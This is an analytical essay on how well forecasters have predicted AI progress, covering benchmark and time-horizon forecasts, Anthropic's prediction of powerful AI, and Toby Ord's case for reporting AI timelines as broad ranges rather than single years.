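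LEAP's time-horizon forecasts show how quickly a forecast can go out of date. When its spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. If it had instead doubled every 135 days, the pace Greenblatt had reported for 2025, it would have reached about 5.6 hours by the end of the year.

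Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two causes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low benchmark scores. On a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

He counts three of his formal forecasts as inside his stated intervals and two as far too slow. This directly tests whether his intervals were the right width, but five forecasts are a very small sample, and two of the three he counts as inside concern the end of 2026, which is still weeks away. If these were 80% intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have three or fewer of five outcomes fall inside them about a quarter of the time.

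Todd's verdict on company leaders depends on how late predictions are scored. He writes that anyone who had stretched the leaders' "six months" to between six and 18 months would have done pretty well, which treats a prediction that comes true a year late as nearly right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts such a prediction as a miss. By September the site's editors had settled five prominent public predictions, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Three of the four failures came from company leaders: Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's about code, discussed below. Neither Todd's list nor the site's is a fair sample of what company leaders said, because people who collect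 the most prominent predictions tend to collect the most extreme ones.

### The 2022 tournament and earlier records

A tournament avoids some of this trouble, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity. Murphy and colleagues explain that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

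By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had resolved. Both groups had given low probabilities to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

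Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030. It came five years earlier, in 2025.

The superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones, because the same general improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes. Multiplying their four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but this wrongly assumes that the outcomes are independent. If the Olympiad gold more or less guaranteed the other three, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43.

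They don't seem to be worse forecasters in general, since their accuracy across all 38 questions was almost the same as the experts'. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it didn't clearly beat a formula that just extended the current trend.

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier contest on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that scores on tests such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of forecasters' distributions. The forecasters' medians were too low, and they also gave far too little probability to fast progress. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.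 The Metaculus crowd did comparatively well in that contest, though Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in one of Metaculus's own AI tournaments had also underestimated benchmark progress. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* gives the crowd a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. That is only modestly better than the 0.25 someone would score by always answering 50%.

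Grace's 2016 survey did better. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 milestones and judged the experts "just right" overall. They had dated six milestones too early and six too late, but only one fell outside their 90% intervals. That low miss rate is encouraging, but the intervals were wide and pooled across experts, and a single researcher's interval might have done much worse.

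### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Forecasts can depend as much on who answers as on the question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual result of 40.7%. Todd had expected only 32% at the end of 2026, so his forecast looks far too slow.

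The forecasters also did fairly well on the other benchmarks. Their median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

The forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even a correct one would have led to only $19.2 billion at the threefold growth that the more optimistic forecasters expected. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

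Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, although Lifland and Kokotajlo found that overall progress was slower than in the scenario. *AI 2027* projected that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic may have made the opposite mistake. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn Greenblatt tried to make the forecast checkable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

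His test date is the start of July 2027. By then, he argued, AI should be able to do AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would. It should also be able to do virtually all the remote research work at any given company in most scientific fields, and the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of this by then, the forecast was wrong.

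Anthropic's wording left its probability unclear. A blog post used the words "we expect", while the formal submission stated only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei, the company's chief executive, had written in his original essay that it could also take much longer. Greenblatt read the company's view as about 50% and put his own probability at about 6%. If powerful AI arrives in time, the result will favour the 50% forecast by more than eight to one, but if it doesn't, the result will favour Greenblatt's by less than two to one, because a 50% forecast often fails.

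Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027 to find out. Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so he worked some out by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* until powerful AI arrived in March 2027:

| Date | What AI does inside an AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast, usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Makes them almost 3 times as fast, usually completes two-week tasks |
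| September 2026 | Makes them 5 times as fast, usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Does virtually all AI research |

He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the table's March 2026 row. Even if events had matched the table through June, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to only about 15%, with a median arrival date at the start of 2031.

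The forecast is still open, but events are behind the schedule in the table. In October METR found that Anthropic's AI was still mostly helping people do research, so it seems unlikely that the same AI will be doing virtually all research engineering by December. Greenblatt's own expectations, however, look too slow. The trend he relied on put METR's 80% time horizon at about 3 hours at the end of 2026, and a model reached that in the spring. He expected AI companies to be earning around $100 billion a year by May 2027, and by Todd's figures OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that about ten months early.

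Amodei's one intermediate prediction, made in March 2025, was that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt judged that it hadn't come true but also thought it was a poor test. At that time AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, but they reported working only 20–40% faster.

If powerful AI arrives in late 2027, Anthropic's forecast will have missed by a few months, which fails Greenblatt's test but is nearly right by Todd's standard. Someone who planned around Anthropic's date will have been better prepared than someone who planned around LEAP's median of 2050 for AGI.

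### How much wider the intervals should be

In many other fields, people give intervals that are too narrow. For *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained various unfamiliar quantities. About 40% of the true answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected ten years of stock-market forecasts from senior US financial executives, whose 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

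If forecasts follow a bell curve centred in the right place, an 80% interval that contains only 36% of outcomes needs to be about 2.7 times as wide. For the earlier forecaster with a median of mid-2032 and a sigma of 0.3, this correction raises sigma to about 0.8 and lengthens the 80% interval from about five and a half years to 17. But for a forecaster who started with a sigma of 0.8, the same correction gives an interval from late 2025 to about 2140, which is too wide to be useful for most planning.

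The executives' results can't show which forecasters need the correction. Someone whose interval already covers decades may have allowed for overconfidence, and widening it again would correct for it twice. But the executives could see how the market had done every year and still didn't learn to widen their intervals, and people forecasting AGI get no such feedback. I would apply most of the correction to forecasts that span only a few years and little to those that already have a long tail.

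Recent AI capabilities mostly arrived earlier than forecasters expected, which suggests widening the early end of forecast intervals more than the late end.

### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil, who differ greatly over how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. In Epoch's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 also expected higher benchmark scores than others did, but both groups were about equally accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risks. A good record on benchmarks is therefore a weak reason to prefer someone's AGI date.

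The far end of a timeline is even harder to check. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo put 24 of his hundred counters after January 2037. People can start to check whether he spread those 24 sensibly only if AGI hasn't arrived by then.

AI may eventually forecast better than people do. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, has changed his mind since arguing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. In a summer 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this difference was far from statistically significant, although four of the professionals outscored every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap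 had been about 20 points.

These contests use questions that resolve soon, so they don't test whether AI can forecast decades ahead. AI forecasters also seem to share people's blind spot about AI. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters this summer gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. About a year ago, the AIs he describes did much worse on conditional questions, such as how the economy will do if one party wins an election. LEAP's question about the date of AGI is also conditional.

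The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

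## Reporting a range, a single year, or both

Nobody can check the far end of a timeline for decades, and most recent forecasts of the near end predicted slower progress than occurred. In response, Toby Ord's essay for Forethought recommends that everyone hold "broad timelines" and communicate them as a range. Ord thinks this should replace the usual argument over whether timelines are short or long. Many forecasters still name a single year, and some of their reasons are good.

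### Ord's case for a wide range

Ord starts with the disagreement among informed people. In early 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil's median for the automation of all remote work was 2045. Both camps have responded to the evidence, but they still disagree. The average wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five in the space of five years, and people now call a timeline of 10 or 20 years long, when they used to call it short.

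Someone who gives a narrow range must therefore believe that informed people whose forecasts fall outside it are almost certainly wrong. Ord finds this unreasonable, because when equals disagree, the other person sees the matter more clearly about half the time. The forecasters also come from different fields and use evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can easily judge.

Ord adds that many of these people have wide distributions themselves. He notes that every estimate in Epoch AI's 2023 summary has an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra each drew a distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the curves overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

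Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. The early half of this forecast looks like a lognormal curve with a sigma of about 1.1, which gives a 21% chance within five years, close to the one in five that Ord states. But that curve would reach 90% after 48 years rather than 100, so he puts much more probability on very late dates than the lognormal does.

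### What "4 years" tells a policy maker

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for TED-AI, which had an early peak and a long tail. The median was about four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

To Ord's split by US presidential term, the last column here adds the chance of arrival in each term if the milestone hasn't arrived before it:

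| Period | Chance as judged in January 2026 | Chance if still outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Present term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| Following term, to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later or never | 24% | |

A government that planned only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. If the milestone had not been reached by January 2029, officials might be tempted to relax just as the chance of reaching it in the coming term rose to about one half.

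Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean roughly "between 3 and 5 years", but Kokotajlo puts under a quarter of his probability in that window. Forecasters may intend a median, but Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, after so many newspapers reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a sharp prediction.

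Ord imagines a smart policy maker who finally understands the forecast and says that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord admits that "no idea" undersells the forecast but considers it a much better summary than "4 years".

Ord also sees a danger in reporting a range. A minister who hears that the experts have no idea may pick whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for better information doesn't help, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are under way, when only crude responses will be possible.

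### When some forecasters know more

"Half the time" is right only for equally well-informed people, and AI forecasters no longer share the same evidence. METR staff spent weeks inside Anthropic, which then redacted most of what they found most informative. Todd also found that some groups forecast the past 18 months better than others. For both reasons, a reader can reasonably give some people's forecasts more weight.

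Giving one forecaster moderately more weight than another doesn't make the range narrow. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the milestone will arrive by 2030, and another gives a 50% chance that it will arrive after 2045. If a reader averages the two, the probability of arrival after 2045 is half the second forecaster's weight. For the reader's 80% interval to end before 2045, that probability has to be less than 10%, so the reader must give the second forecaster less than a fifth of the weight and trust the first more than four times as much. A track record on benchmarks can't justify that large a difference, and even METR's staff were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

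Better evidence can still move the centre of the range a long way. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, who built the model that counts failed attempts at AGI, calls METR's findings a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. AI is speeding up research more than he had expected, and it is improving faster. He considers the findings only a moderate reason to think that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. A reader who accepts both judgements will move a lot of probability to the next few years but keep a long tail in case progress stops accelerating before superintelligence.

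Patel's change of mind also supports Ord. Ord had used Patel's 2032 median as an example of wide uncertainty. By November, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 and wrote that three months had changed his views "a ton". Someone whose forecast can move by years in three months has good reason to report a wide range before and after it moves.

Ord's point about other people's wide distributions is weaker, because it may count the same disagreement twice. Some forecasters have already widened their distributions because others disagree with them. Ryan Greenblatt tries to avoid this by usually stating probabilities close to those he would give without deferring to anyone. When he does defer, his distribution gets a bit wider and his median later. Few other forecasters say which kind of probability they are giving, so a reader who copies the width of their distributions can't tell how much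 of it comes from evidence about AI.

### Whether a wide range can be wrong

Ord's forecast of "3 to 100 years" can be tested, despite its width, because he attached probabilities to dates. He gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, while Kokotajlo gave 28% to his own milestone over roughly the same period. If the two milestones were the same, an arrival in that time would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 2.8 to one, while no arrival would favour Ord's by only 1.25 to one. If the milestone still had not arrived by January 2037, that would favour Ord's forecast by a little over two to one, since he gives later dates slightly more than half of his probability and Kokotajlo gave them 24%.

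Events can correct a wide forecast, but they do so much faster if the milestone arrives early than if it arrives late. A forecaster who is wrong about the late tail can work a whole career before events reveal the error.

The range may not shrink as the years pass. The AI Futures Project said another year of data should reduce the uncertainty on average, "or else we're messing something up". But if the new data made the milestone look further away, the group might become less confident, because the remaining probability would spread over more years. For example, the lognormal forecaster with a median of mid-2032 has an 80% interval 17.0 years long in mid-2025. If the milestone hasn't been reached by the start of 2030, the interval runs from autumn 2030 to early 2048, or 17.4 years.

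When a forecaster's interval moves later with the calendar, critics could easily mistake the change for evasion. The forecaster's best defence is to have written down, in 2025, a 29% chance of arrival by the start of 2030, because readers can score that number but have very little to score in a moving interval.

### Planning for early and late arrival

Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge against early arrival by putting more effort into planning for it than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if it happens. He suspects that the communities already working on AI risk have gone further and are in effect betting on early arrival.

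He thinks these communities undervalue slow projects. A book needs about five years to have an effect. Since he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner than that, the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He once thought there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

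If advanced AI arrives late, the world would also have changed by then. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, and China may have spent 13 years building its own chip industry in response to export controls. Ord therefore wants some people to avoid plans that depend on who is in power now, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

Greenblatt accepts the wide distribution but replies that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He considers early arrival more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. He also thinks people can target their work better if the world still resembles the present one, and he expects them to think more practically about a near deadline. He adds that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, more so than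 work aimed at late arrival does if AI comes early.

Much of this disagreement comes down to two numbers. Suppose that work aimed at early arrival does L times as much good when AI comes within five years as work aimed at late arrival does when it comes later, and that neither kind is any use in the other case. With Greenblatt's 50%, the early work is better if L is above 1. With Ord's 20%, L has to be above 4. Some usefulness in the wrong case lowers the bar. If early work does half as much good as late work when AI is late, and late work does a quarter as much good as early work when AI is early, Ord's threshold falls to about 2.7. (Part of the gap between 50% and 20% isn't a disagreement at all, since automated AI research should come before Ord's transformative AI.)

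Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note, tries to estimate how much good people's work can do if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, mainly because a fast early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On that estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as cutting it by 1.3–1.5 points in the 2027 case.

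According to the note, experienced researchers who can start at once plausibly meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because they need time to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars. Work to improve futures in which no takeover happens probably does the most good if AI is more than ten years away. Greenblatt says this kind of work is the objection he sympathizes with most, but he doubts it deserves a large share of people's effort.

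Two people with the same wide distribution can sensibly choose different work. A researcher with the right skills today may have an L well above 4, while a first-year student may have an L close to zero.

### What a named year is good for

Forecasters who name a date give other people something to dispute. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so they tried to be concrete even though this meant describing only one of many possible futures. They also planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

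A date also makes it easier to see why a forecaster has changed their mind. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because he now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

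Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that change by itself brings the date forward by about six months. A reader who thinks Kokotajlo was too impressed by one model can add those six months back to his date. If he had given only the range "between 2027 and 2050", he could have changed both assumptions without anyone noticing.

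But people who plan around a single year can easily misuse it. The leader of PauseAI US, a campaign group, complains that some people treat their median as a deadline, dropping a project that might do the most good in 2029 and spending months looking for a faster one, which usually turns out to be worse. A median is a bad deadline because half of the probability lies after it.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

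Erdil's median was 2040 and Kokotajlo's was 2027, but Erdil was forecasting full automation and Kokotajlo the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz lists six possible endpoints for a timeline, including an AI with particular abilities, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Two people who agree on the date of every one of these could still give years far apart if they choose different endpoints.

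They did disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Patel reports one side put at about 20% and the other at more than 50%. Erdil traced the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI improves AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, perhaps achieving ten years of progress in six months. He put the chance of this at 10–20% over three years because he didn't think the evidence justified more.

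The 2040 median doesn't show this part of his view. If an intelligence explosion would lead to full automation within a few years, 20 of Erdil's hundred counters lie early, and only 30 of the other 80 have to fall by 2040 to make that year his median. That means he gives full automation less than a 40% chance by 2040 if the explosion doesn't happen. His curve may well have one hump before the early 2030s and another after 2040, with few counters near 2040 itself.

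The probabilities for 2029 are also easier to test. If the explosion happens by then, the result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to one, and if it doesn't, it will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to one. Some of Erdil's predictions can be checked even sooner. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

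Even in this conversation, Patel turns a probability into a date in the introduction, saying that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo had begun more cautiously, saying that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027 but might come in 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate a lot afterwards, though he was somewhat uncertain about that too.

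People with similar probabilities also gave different advice. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. In their November update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI work if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is high enough to justify drastic measures on some views of the danger, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what a pause would achieve.

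### One forecast in four formats

Kokotajlo's January forecast could appear in any of these forms:

| Format | What the reader sees | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median alone | End of 2030 | One date that is easy to remember and track | The chance of a much earlier or later arrival |
| Median and 80% interval | End of 2030; from 2027 to after 2050 | How unsure the forecaster is | The chance by any other date, and how much of the last tenth is "never" |
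| Two fixed dates | 28% by January 2029, 76% by January 2037 | The risk within a given planning period | The median, and everything after 2037 |
| Full curve | A probability for each year and for "never", with the conditions | The whole forecast | Which parts rest on evidence and which on guesswork |

The interval is probably the best short way to show how sure a forecaster is, but its late end depends on the part of the curve that forecasters know least about. If Kokotajlo had moved a few counters from the 2040s to the 2060s, the interval would have been much wider, without affecting anyone's plans for the next decade.

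Probabilities for fixed dates suit planners better than the 20% and 80% dates Adamczewski proposes reporting, because events such as an election or the end of a grant already have dates. Fixed dates also make two forecasters directly comparable, as they did with Erdil and Kokotajlo. But the format can change the answer. In Grace's survey, researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates had much later medians than those who gave dates for fixed probabilities.

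Ord once suggested a version without percentages for people who don't think in distributions: leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is easy to say to a friend, but "can't rule out" could mean 2% or 40%, and a government might prepare for a 40% chance but ignore a 2% chance.

Only the full curve shows the whole forecast, but few people will study it. Most of its useful content fits in a sentence. Kokotajlo could have said that AI had a 28% chance of matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by January 2029, a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 76% chance by January 2037. That sentence gives a year to people who want to track one and shows that it is the middle of a wide range.

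It would still need to state whether the figures allow for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no substantial slowdown. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, combined them with a forecasting panel's estimates of how long governments or companies might hold development back. This moved the November medians for TED-AI seven to nine months later. The effect can look bigger when expressed as a probability for a fixed date. In Oscar's example, someone who gives a 20% chance that TED-AI won't have arrived by the end of 2028 might raise that to 40% after allowing for a slowdown. That would double the chance that a project finishing then is in time.
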